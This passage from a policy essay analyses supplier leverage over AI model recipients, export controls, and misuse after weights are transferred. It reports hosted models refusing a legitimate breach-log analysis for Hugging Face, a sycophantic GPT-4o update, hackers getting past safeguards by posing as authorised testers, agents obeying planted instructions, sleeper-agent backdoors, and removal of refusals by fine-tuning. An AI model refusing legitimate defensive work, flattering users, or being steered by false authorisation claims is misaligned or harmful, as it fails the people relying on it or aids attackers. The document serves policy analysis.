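The restored service differed from the original. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead, and users would be notified. Many subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, after which they had to pay for it with usage credits. Since the launch, Anthropic had also required customers to let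 it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Within a month, Fable's users had experienced all six of the powers listed above. Rationing and pricing were ordinary commercial decisions, and the company had safety reasons for the classifier and the data retention, but a supplier with worse motives could use the same controls.

The government required more than the repair of one fault. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The reporting commitment is close to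 Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, since the government will learn some of what users do with the models without running them itself.

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. The supplier's government controlled access, and the company only carried out its decision. A foreign ministry that had chosen Anthropic for its good record with customers would have been judging the wrong party, because the company could not have kept a promise of uninterrupted access. The suspension deprived Anthropic of the use of its best product while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but the officials who ordered it suffered little of the harm. Schelling notes that a threat is more believable if the person who decides whether to carry it out does not have to bear the consequences. A foreign state should therefore probably take a threat from Washington more seriously than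 the same threat from a company.

Anthropic bargained with the Commerce Department over the order and made the concessions. The order demanded nothing of foreign governments, none of which had lost Fable for refusing Washington something or could have regained it by giving way. The case is therefore strong evidence that the United States can cut off foreign users of a hosted model, but weak evidence that it would do so to coerce a government. The order did set a precedent, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without an order.

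Carrying out this threat also cut off American customers, because it was difficult to check the nationality of many millions of individual users. A supplier can still threaten a single country, because a ministry has an account in its own name, which the supplier can close without closing anyone else's.

The loss was probably modest for most users, because they still had Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. But some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and called for Europe to secure its own AI. They may have been thinking less of those weeks than of a possible order that would cover every American model and come with a demand.

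### Hosted models refuse the breach logs

The attack on Hugging Face in July began with a dataset that ran malicious code on one of the company's machines. From there the attackers' AI agents collected passwords and access keys, and over a weekend they moved through several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face did not yet know that the agents ran on OpenAI's models when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) announced this five days later.

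According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the hosted models Claude Opus and Fable rejected the attack logs. To the supplier, someone investigating an attack looks much like someone preparing one. The security team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

The refusal was automatic, not an attempt to coerce Hugging Face, and it came with no demand that the team could have met to end it. OpenMined says the model was capable of the analysis and attributes the refusal to the supplier's inability to verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems and that the people sending them were its security staff. Better identity checks might have solved the problem without any transfer. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hosting also lets a supplier repair safeguards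 later.

The case shows that a fallback has to be ready to use when access is lost. The team lost access to the hosted models for this job during an emergency, when a few weeks' delay would have made any substitute nearly worthless. It recovered quickly because somebody had already published a capable model and the team had the machines and skills to run it. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. A small ministry without suitable hardware could have downloaded GLM-5.2 on the same day and still been unable to use it for months.

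The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stressed that the team had tried American models before falling back on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai. Fortune (2026) reported that the turn to a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack. Z.ai was not involved, but by publishing GLM-5.2 it had reduced what American suppliers could withhold from anyone able to run the model. A supplier that never transfers a model can therefore still lose leverage when a rival transfers one.

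### How much leverage a transfer removes

The earlier definition of leverage compared what a recipient achieves with access and what it achieves with its fallback. After a transfer the recipient has two fallbacks, its old one and its own copy of the model, and it will use whichever is better:

L = S − max(F, W − c)

Here L is the supplier's leverage, S the value of the service to the recipient after fees, F the value of the old fallback, W the value of the transferred model and c the cost of running it. All five need the same unit. For the finance ministry, this could be a thousand tax files cleared a month. The cost of chips, electricity and staff would then be converted into the number of files clerks could clear for the same money.

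Suppose the service is worth 100 to the ministry and the old fallback is worth 60. Before a transfer there is no W, so the leverage is 100 − 60 = 40. The supplier then hands over a model that is worth 90 to the ministry and costs 10 to run. The model is worth less than the service, perhaps because it is a slightly older version and comes without the supplier's tools. Running its own copy gives the ministry 90 − 10 = 80, which is more than the old fallback's 60, so the leverage falls to 100 − 80 = 20.

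Half of the remaining 20 comes from the service being better than the copy (100 − 90). The other half is the cost of running the copy, which the ministry would have to bear if the service ended. In general, as long as the copy is the better fallback, the leverage that remains is (S − W) + c. The example in which leverage fell to zero assumed that the copy was as good as the service and cost nothing to run.

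Different numbers give quite different results. In each of these cases S is 100:

| Situation | F | W | c | L before | L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Running the copy is expensive | 60 | 90 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| The ministry already runs a good rival model | 85 | 90 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| The copy is as good as the service | 60 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
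| The copy also does work that the service refuses | 60 | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

A transfer changes nothing if the ministry would still prefer its old fallback, either because running the copy costs too much or because the fallback was already better than the copy. In the second case, the supplier had little leverage to give up. Leverage reaches zero when W − c is at least as large as S. Since running a model always costs something, this requires the copy to give the recipient something the service doesn't, such as privacy or freedom from refusals. (If W − c is larger than S, the formula gives a negative number, which means the recipient would rather use its own copy anyway.) The hosted models that refused to process Hugging Face's breach logs were worth nothing for that job, so a threat to withdraw them would have given no leverage over it.

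These figures describe one moment, and fallbacks improve with time. If the service stopped tomorrow, the ministry's old fallback might be worth only 20 in the first week, while staff regained access to a system they had stopped using. After a year of hiring clerks and testing other models, it might be worth 75. Without a transfer, the supplier's leverage would be 80 in the first week and 25 after a year, but it would be 20 at both times if the ministry already had a copy running. A transfer therefore reduces the supplier's leverage most in the first weeks of a dispute, when the threat of a sudden cut-off is strongest. A copy that the ministry cannot run yet because it is still ordering chips reduces that leverage much less.

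Even a partial fall in leverage can decide whether a demand succeeds. Suppose Washington demands a change in trade policy that would make the ministry's government 30 worse off. The government will give way if it believes it would lose 40 by refusing, but not if it would lose only 20. It should also discount the threat if it doubts that Washington would carry it out. If it sees a 50% chance of that, leverage of 40 is worth only 20 to Washington, and leverage of 20 is worth only 10.

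Premise 3 is right about the copy, because the supplier can no longer threaten to take away the 80 that the ministry gets from its own machines. But the conclusion needs qualifying, because the supplier can still threaten to withdraw whatever the service adds to that, and this amount grows if the service improves while the copy stays the same.

### The value of a promise that nobody can break

A supplier that wanted to reassure the ministry could promise never to cut it off. Forethought's proposed project would make a similar promise to outsiders by undertaking not to use AI against their sovereignty. But the supplier would be most tempted to break its promise in a serious dispute, which is the only time the ministry would need it.

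Schelling discusses the same difficulty between businesses. A company that no court could hold to its contracts would find it hard to borrow money or sign a deal, and so, in Schelling's words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". States often can't give each other this assurance, because no court can force a powerful government to keep its word, but they can sometimes remove the temptation to break it. Schelling's example is two countries that both want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy its usefulness to be sure of each other. A transfer of weights works similarly, except that it destroys nothing of value to the recipient. The supplier gives up the means of breaking its promise, so the ministry no longer has to guess how a future American president will behave.

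This is why it matters that the transfer is irrevocable, apart from how useful the model is. If the supplier could switch off the copy, it would no longer count in the formula during the dispute for which the ministry wanted it, and leverage would return to 40.

The assurance also affects what the ministry does before any dispute. Economists use the term hold-up for cases where one party makes an investment that only pays off if it keeps dealing with the other, and the other then demands better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to operate it. The next-best customer at that site would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher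 can claim that business is bad and push the price down almost to $3,500, gaining nearly $2,000 a day. The owner will accept, since moving the press or switching customers would be no better.

The press owner can also have leverage over the publisher if the publisher could not find another press at short notice. The owner can allege breakdowns or unusual repair costs and ask for more money, and the publisher would find it hard to prove in court that the claims were false. Even with a perfectly clear contract, the owner could threaten to remove the press illegally. The threat would be effective because a few days without a newspaper would seriously harm the publisher before any judge could act.

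A ministry that redesigns its work around a hosted model is in the publisher's position. Suppose the redesign costs 15 a month when spread over the life of the new system. With the numbers from the first example, the service is worth 40 more than the old fallback, so the ministry comes out 25 ahead if the supplier makes no further demands. But once the ministry has spent the money, the supplier or its government could demand concessions worth up to 40. The ministry would rather concede 39 than lose the service, and it would then be 14 worse off than if it had never started.

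A cautious ministry might therefore keep its old system running alongside the new one, or not adopt the model at all. Klein and colleagues expect both reactions, which they describe as paying for standby facilities and avoiding investments that would lock a firm in. The money spent this way is lost even if nobody ever makes a threat. A transfer improves the worst case if the same redesign works for the ministry's own copy. The ministry can then always fall back on 80, which is 20 better than before and still leaves it 5 ahead after paying for the redesign. It can go ahead without trusting the supplier, and the supplier may gain a service customer it would not otherwise have had.

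A long contract backed by the supplier's reputation may also be enough. A company that wants to sell to a hundred governments has a good reason not to exploit one of them, and Klein and colleagues think the fear of losing future business prevents much of this exploitation in ordinary commerce. Their theory's most famous historical example, General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body, is also much weaker evidence than it once seemed, because later archival research found the standard account badly inaccurate. Firms may own their equipment for many other reasons. But commercial reputation gives much less protection against a supplier's government, which may care more about a security dispute than about the company's sales. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep Fable running, but they did not protect its customers from the June order.

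How much a user should pay for this protection depends on how urgent its work is. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't. A press owner could do great damage to a newspaper by withholding the press for a day, but a book publisher can send the job to another printer anywhere in the country. Similarly, a ministry that uses AI to draft annual reports loses little by renting, but one that uses it to defend its networks during an attack has a much better reason to want its own copy.

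After a transfer, the supplier still has to rely on the recipient to keep its promises. In a private transfer, the recipient may have agreed to guard the file, keep it away from its armed forces or keep paying a fee. While the recipient used the model as a service, the supplier could respond to a breach by closing the account. Once the recipient has the weights, it has the same temptation to break its word that the supplier had before, and the supplier has lost its simplest way of responding.

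## What holds over recipients survive a transfer

Once the finance ministry has its own copy of a model, nobody can take that model away. But the ministry will still want the next model, replacement chips, staff who can run the system and perhaps a loan to pay for all this. The supplier or its government may control some of these. The main objection to premise 3 is therefore that the supplier keeps most of its hold over the recipient after the transfer.

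Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, makes this case about China. She accepts that a recipient can keep a downloaded file forever and run it on its own machines. But the file is useless without chips, data centres, software and trained people. These cost far more than the free model, and Chinese companies supply them too. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to bring customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since it published Kimi K3. Above all, Sharma argues, countries need the next release, and China's advantage lies in "being the supplier everyone must return to".

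### The comparison with Huawei

Sharma compares open models with the telecom equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries. In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled company, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded the contracts without competition, took on more than a decade of repayments and lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to win some back. Chinese equipment has also been expensive to remove in the United States. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take it out of rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and the work is still unfinished six years later.

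Sharma's evidence supports only the claim that a customer with one supplier gets worse terms. She notes that nobody has publicly confirmed state espionage through a back door in Huawei's equipment, and she gives no case in which Beijing threatened to switch off a network. Ethiopia reduced its reliance on one supplier by finding a second, but both were Chinese, so this presumably helped it more against the companies than against their government.

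Models are also much easier to replace than mobile networks, which require crews to visit every mast. To replace K3, the ministry would download another model, test it and fine-tune it. The changes it had made to K3's weights would not carry over, but it could reuse the same training examples, and K3 could stay in use until the new model was ready. Sharma concedes most of this. She thinks a ministry can currently move to an American model within a few months, and points out that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases.

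She worries that leaving will become harder. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and when its latest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. Huawei has also promised to train 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. If a country's engineers, tools and chips all suited one family of models, changing the model would mean changing the rest. Moving a Chinese model to American chips currently takes days, so this is more a forecast about the 2030s than a description of 2026.

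Some people in China hope for the same result. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that take Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. The paper also compares China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July, with the development bank that Beijing set up a decade earlier. The bank's main resource was finance, and the new organisation's is access to models. Weights are a poor instrument for Zhang's purpose because anyone who downloads an open model receives all of it at once, whereas a bank pays out a loan in stages and can stop if the borrower ignores its conditions. China would therefore have to attach its conditions to something it had not yet handed over.

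### Malaysia and the supply of chips

In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. According to Sharma, the government retracted the announcement within a day, amid pressure from Washington. About a week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export controls.

The case only partly fits Sharma's argument. Malaysia had free access to the weights and still gave way, as she would expect, but to a government that had supplied neither the model nor the chips. Sharma herself remarks that the episode showed American leverage. The objection was probably to the hardware, since Malaysia could have run the same DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips without breaching that guidance. The case is therefore weak evidence that China gains power by giving models away. It better supports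 the claim that a state with a model of its own can still be vulnerable through its hardware and trade.

A ministry that buys chips is also choosing which government can interrupt the supply. Chinese chips would free it from Washington, but it would need many more of them. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that matching one Nvidia chip takes four Huawei chips, and that Chinese production capacity is still limited. If this ratio held for K3, the ministry would need 80 Huawei chips instead of 20 Nvidia chips, and more electricity and space to run them.

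Refusing to sell a recipient more chips hurts it much more slowly than closing its account, because the chips it already has keep working. Suppose the ministry owns 24 chips, needs 20 to run K3 and loses a tenth of its chips to faults each year. If the seller refused to replace any, the ministry could keep running K3 for a little under two years. Unlike a ministry that rents its computers, it would have that time to look for another seller, buy second-hand chips or move to a smaller model.

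### How leverage returns after a transfer

The next release matters more than chips in most cases, and the leverage formula from the previous section shows how. At the time of the transfer, the service was worth 100 to the ministry. Its own copy was worth 80 after running costs, so the supplier's leverage was 20. If the supplier improves the service until it is worth 130, and the copy stays the same:

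L = 130 − 80 = 50

The supplier now has more leverage than it did before it transferred anything, when it had 40. A demand that would leave the ministry's government 30 worse off would have failed just after the transfer but would succeed now.

The transfer has still made a difference, because without it the ministry would have only its old fallback, worth 60, and leverage would be 130 − 60 = 70. In the table, the service improves by 10 a year, while the old fallback either never improves or gains 15 a year, perhaps because other companies keep publishing better open models.

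| Year | Value of the service | Leverage with a copy (fallback stays at 60) | Leverage without a copy (fallback stays at 60) | Leverage with a copy (fallback gains 15 a year) | Leverage without a copy (fallback gains 15 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 110 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 120 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 130 | 50 | 70 | 25 | 25 |

If nobody else publishes good models, leverage passes its original level after two years, but the copy always keeps it 20 lower than it would be without the transfer. If rivals do publish good models, the transferred copy is obsolete by the second year, and competition reduces leverage instead. The second case is closer to the situation in 2026. Sharma cites independent measures that placed K3 within one generation of the American frontier in July.

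The transfer leaves the ministry with a floor of 80, which it keeps even if it refuses everything else, however good the service becomes and however much the supplier demands for it. Sharma is right that the supplier's leverage can grow back, but that leverage covers only what the service adds above this floor. The worst the supplier can do is return the ministry to the position it was in when it received the model. That is a large improvement for a government that fears a crisis in which its offices stop working, but much less of one for a government that mainly wants to keep up with its neighbours.

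The floor can also fall. If a chip shortage raised the cost of running the copy from 10 to 35, the copy would be worth 90 − 35 = 55. The old fallback, worth 60, would then be the better option, and leverage over the service worth 130 would be 130 − 60 = 70, as if no transfer had happened.

Even with plenty of chips, the copy may lose value in work where the ministry competes with somebody. An old model can summarise as many tax files next year as it does this year, although staff will have to supply it with new tax laws. But a model that defends the ministry's network will protect it less well once attackers have the next release, even if it runs on the same chips. In that kind of work, a supplier that gives an improvement to other states but withholds it from one leaves that state worse off than it is today.

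### Threats and refused benefits

The leverage of 50 can arise in two ways. If the ministry has gone back to the improved service, the supplier can threaten to cut it off, dropping the ministry from 130 to 80. If the ministry has stayed with its own copy, it is already at 80, and the supplier can only refuse to raise it to 130. Coercion, as defined at the start, means threatening to make a recipient worse off. This plainly covers the cut-off, but whether it covers the refusal depends on the baseline used to judge "worse off".

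Robert Nozick discussed this problem in his essay *Coercion* (1969). On his account, a threat makes someone's situation worse than it would be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes it better. In one of his examples, a dealer who usually sells an addict drugs for $20 will one day hand them over only if the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat, because the addict could normally have bought the drugs with money. If the usual dealer has just been arrested and a stranger makes the same proposal, it is an offer, even though the addict has the same choice.

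"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two can conflict. In another of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick suggested that where the two differ, the right baseline is the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

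A supplier that has given the ministry every new version for five years, and then demands a trade concession before handing over the next, resembles the regular dealer, while one that transferred a single model and promised nothing more resembles the stranger. An explicit promise strengthens the recipient's claim. Forethought's proposed international project would promise cheap API access to countries in good standing. Cutting off a country that had kept its side of the bargain, in order to extract a new concession, would therefore be a threat on either reading of "expected".

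International law makes a similar distinction. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo and aid cuts did not violate the general ban on intervening in another state's affairs. A state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The court still found the embargo unlawful because it broke the two countries' treaty of friendship and commerce. A state that wants a legal claim to the next release should therefore have the supplier's state promise it in a treaty.

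For the ministry's immediate decision, it may not matter whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Giving up 30 to meet a demand is worthwhile if the ministry keeps or gains 50 by doing so. The main difference is the disruption caused by a cut-off. A ministry that has reorganised its work around the new service would have to undo this within days of losing it, and might be well below 80 for the first few weeks. A supplier can't create the same emergency by refusing a release, because a ministry that never received the service has nothing to undo.

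A supplier that publishes its models also can't easily withhold the next release from one country. When Moonshot publishes K3's successor, Brazil's finance ministry will get it along with everybody else. To deny it to Brazil, Moonshot would have to publish nothing, which would hurt all its other users and probably its own business, so nobody would believe such a threat over a single trade dispute. This is a gap in Sharma's argument. Her strongest example of continuing dependence gives China little power over any particular country while the releases remain public, though it would give China much more if Beijing decided who could have each new model.

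### China's draft export controls

Beijing took a step in this direction on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Until then it had mostly encouraged open models. Cheung and Wang trace this encouragement to China's shortage of computing power, because outside developers improve a published model and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Liang puts China's computing power at 5% of America's. Beijing also wants its own ministries, banks and armed forces to hold weights. Zhang and a co-author argue that a domestic closed model would keep the data in China but leave users exposed to a provider that could cut them off, which is premise 3 applied inside a single country.

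However, President Xi Jinping's July speech calling for openness also called for AI to stay secure and controllable, as Webster (2026) pointed out in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* By then, Sharma and others had seen reports that Beijing was considering controls on weights.

The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A large model falls under the restrictions if it meets any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article:

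- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size limit, as are Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under the limit but qualifies because of its ranking. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the draft would also ban the export of any model trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size.

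What happens to a restricted model depends mainly on how a foreigner gets it. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* gives the commerce ministry's explanation that the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country, and that a service does not move it. For a model over one of the three limits, the draft works like this:

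| How the foreign user gets the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| API, app, website or a light version on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| A Chinese company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Easier procedures |
| The developer installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's machines | Restricted, so it needs a licence |

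Beijing accepts premise 1 by exempting public weights. It cannot retrieve K3 from foreign computers and does not propose to try. The American government made the same distinction in January 2025, in a rule it later withdrew. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights.

The draft also leaves Chinese companies free to sell access that they or Beijing can later withdraw, but requires a licence for the private transfer of an unpublished model, which they can't withdraw. Beijing may want to keep its leverage over foreign states, or it may only want to stop foreign companies acquiring Chinese technology. Either motive would explain the rule, but there is good evidence for the second. Rong links the draft to Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose makers moved to Singapore and agreed to sell the business to Meta for more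 than $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and says it targets no particular country.

The treatment of public releases is also evidence against a plan to coerce. Automatic licences for publishing new models to the whole world would defeat any attempt by Beijing to ration them among foreign governments. A foreign ministry would need Beijing's approval to get a private copy of ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but if Baidu published the same weights, the ministry could download them.

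Until the final list takes effect, companies must register listed exports before making them. This rule had little visible effect in its first week. On 22 October an account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could publish their models and license them abroad. 第一财经's *MINIMAX* (2026), a Chinese news item, adds that MiniMax's registration covers some unreleased models. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November.

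Even a registration requirement gives officials a point at which they could later start refusing exports. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) treats the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models if it wanted to. Beijing would need few new procedures to do so. At a court roundtable in May, the law professor Chen Bing proposed security reviews for frontier models and a ban, in principle, on publishing the most sensitive ones, and the commerce ministry has already discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. In a small sign of selective treatment, the draft would also give extra support to exports that are part of cooperation between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If Beijing ever replaced automatic licences with case-by-case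 approval, members would probably be first in line, and access to the next release would give Beijing the kind of leverage that Sharma describes.

### Behaviour built into the weights

A supplier can also influence recipients through the model it has already delivered. Training determines which subjects a model avoids, whose version of a disputed event it repeats and how carefully it writes code, and these traits transfer with the weights. They influence every user who doesn't notice them, but they aren't leverage in the sense used here, because the supplier cannot threaten to remove or strengthen them.

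Some of this behaviour is easy to find. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often, and that agents built on its most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. A ministry that gave such an agent foreign documents would have good reason to worry about this weakness, whether or not DeepSeek intended it.

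Recipients can retrain a model to remove behaviour they don't want. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, for example, R1 had recited Beijing's position on Taiwan instead of answering. Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics that China censors, and used the list to build a classifier that picked out 40,000 relevant user prompts in several languages. It then trained the model on factual answers to those prompts. The retrained model showed almost no censorship on a test set of more than 1,000 questions, and did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning.

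The repair was good but not complete. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, used an automated method to search models for subjects they refuse to discuss. A smaller version of R1 1776 did well at full precision, but some of the refusals came back when the researchers tested a copy with its weights rounded to fewer bits. Rounding is a common way to save money on chips, so a recipient that retrains a model should test the version it will run.

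Perplexity also knew what it was looking for, whereas few people would have thought to check for the flaw that the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025. CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software, sometimes mentioning a politically sensitive place or group irrelevant to the task. Without any such mention, 19% of the code had serious security weaknesses, compared with 27% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The company tested the weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have been the cause. It doubted that DeepSeek had planned this and thought it was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line.

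A deliberately planted flaw could be even harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained models against prompts that brought out a similar hidden behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The researchers had chosen the trigger themselves, but a ministry testing a foreign model would have to guess it.

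A hosted model has the same problems and gives the ministry fewer ways to deal with them. The ministry can send test questions, but it cannot examine the weights or retrain them as it likes, and the supplier may change the model the day after the tests. Holding the weights therefore weakens this kind of influence but does not remove it.

How much a transfer weakens the supplier's hold depends on how many others have the same model. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief from December 2025, Meinhardt, Nong, Webster and colleagues warn that the spread of Chinese open models could change which countries others rely on and affect the safety of AI worldwide. But widely used models also get more scrutiny. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the American government all examined DeepSeek's weights at their own expense, and a small ministry can read their results and download the repaired model for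 free. A state that receives a model privately would have to do this work itself, or ask the supplier's permission to show the weights to someone who could.

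## Misuse after a transfer: no recall and no later safeguards

So far, the concern has been protecting the recipient from the supplier. In a case of misuse, someone uses the model to harm others, and the supplier wants to stop them. According to premise 4, the supplier would stop misuse with the same controls it could use against a ministry, so a transfer ends both powers.

### One incident under different arrangements

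Between May and August 2026, a hacking group that worked in Spanish and English attacked Argentine health care providers and broke into at least 15 organisations. It used DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Claude, with one AI agent directing the steps of an attack and another carrying them out. The security company CrowdStrike has evidence that the group stole medical records from at least one victim, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. CrowdStrike also studied three other groups, and all four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be running authorised security tests.

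If the group had used only Claude, its requests would have passed through Anthropic's servers, where monitoring software might have detected that one customer was probing hospital networks. CrowdStrike could also have sent Anthropic some of the prompts to look up. Anthropic could then have closed the account within minutes and updated its filters to catch similar false claims from all users, much as it added a new classifier before Fable 5 returned. It could have searched its older logs for other customers who had used the same trick and warned the hospitals they had targeted. If that had not been enough, it could have withdrawn the model.

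These steps are often less effective than they sound. A group that loses one account can open another. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's study reached Claude through a proxy service in China and had other AI tools as fallbacks, so closing one account might have barely delayed it. Logs are also useful only if somebody spots the attack in them. CrowdStrike could study the four groups because they had carelessly left their servers open to the public.

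Now suppose that the group had run only a downloaded copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek could do almost nothing. If DeepSeek had instead given the weights privately to one ministry, and an employee there had attacked the hospitals, most of the steps would still be possible, but the ministry would have to take them:

| Step | Hosted model | Weights given privately to a ministry | Published weights |
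|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the misuse | The supplier searches its logs | The ministry searches its logs, if it keeps any | Investigators need evidence from the attackers or victims |
| Close the account | The supplier can do this | The ministry can lock out the employee | There is no account to close |
| Update the filters | The supplier does it for everyone | The ministry decides | Each user decides |
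| Check other users | The supplier searches all accounts | The ministry checks its own staff | Nobody has a list of users |
| Withdraw the model | The supplier switches it off | The ministry can switch off its copy | The supplier can only stop offering new downloads |

Premise 4 is therefore right about the supplier, but the public loses less protection if the recipient is willing and able to do what the supplier no longer can. A ministry has good reason to stop an employee who uses the model to attack hospitals, but if the ministry itself ordered the attack, nobody would be both able and willing to stop it.

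In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, whose weights it had not released. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI could not have replaced their copies.

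### Why a corrected version does not replace the old one

A developer that finds a fault in a published model can publish a better version. A hospital that uses the model to write discharge letters will probably install it, but attackers will keep the old version because the fault makes it useful to them. If the model is hosted, the supplier can replace the old version for every user, including the attackers.

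Even if the developer made the new version so much better in other ways that attackers wanted it, they could remove the safeguards from that version too. Attackers may also be slow to switch, since CrowdStrike found that the four groups almost always used older models, which tend to be cheaper. Even well-meaning recipients can be slow to update. A ministry that has fine-tuned and tested its copy would have to do both again, and it may reasonably put this off if the old version works well.

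Withdrawing a model still does some good. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. The failed withdrawals of WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice suggest that withdrawal helps mostly when few people want the model.

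### How long built-in safeguards last

The supplier has to put safeguards in place before the transfer, because it cannot impose anything on an unwilling user later. It can supply filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, but whoever runs the model can leave them out. The UK institute still recommends these filters because they stop some accidents and unskilled misuse, and they help honest companies that build products on the model.

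Training the model to refuse harmful requests lasts a little longer, because the refusals are in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. The institute's researchers found that users need only minutes and dozens of training examples to undo even the methods designed to resist this. Many attackers would not need to do the work themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared within months of its release. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 22 million downloads in 30 days across the thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed (Alger, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person or program can download a file many times, and many users may just be tired of needless refusals. But the count does show that removing safeguards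 no longer requires specialist skill.

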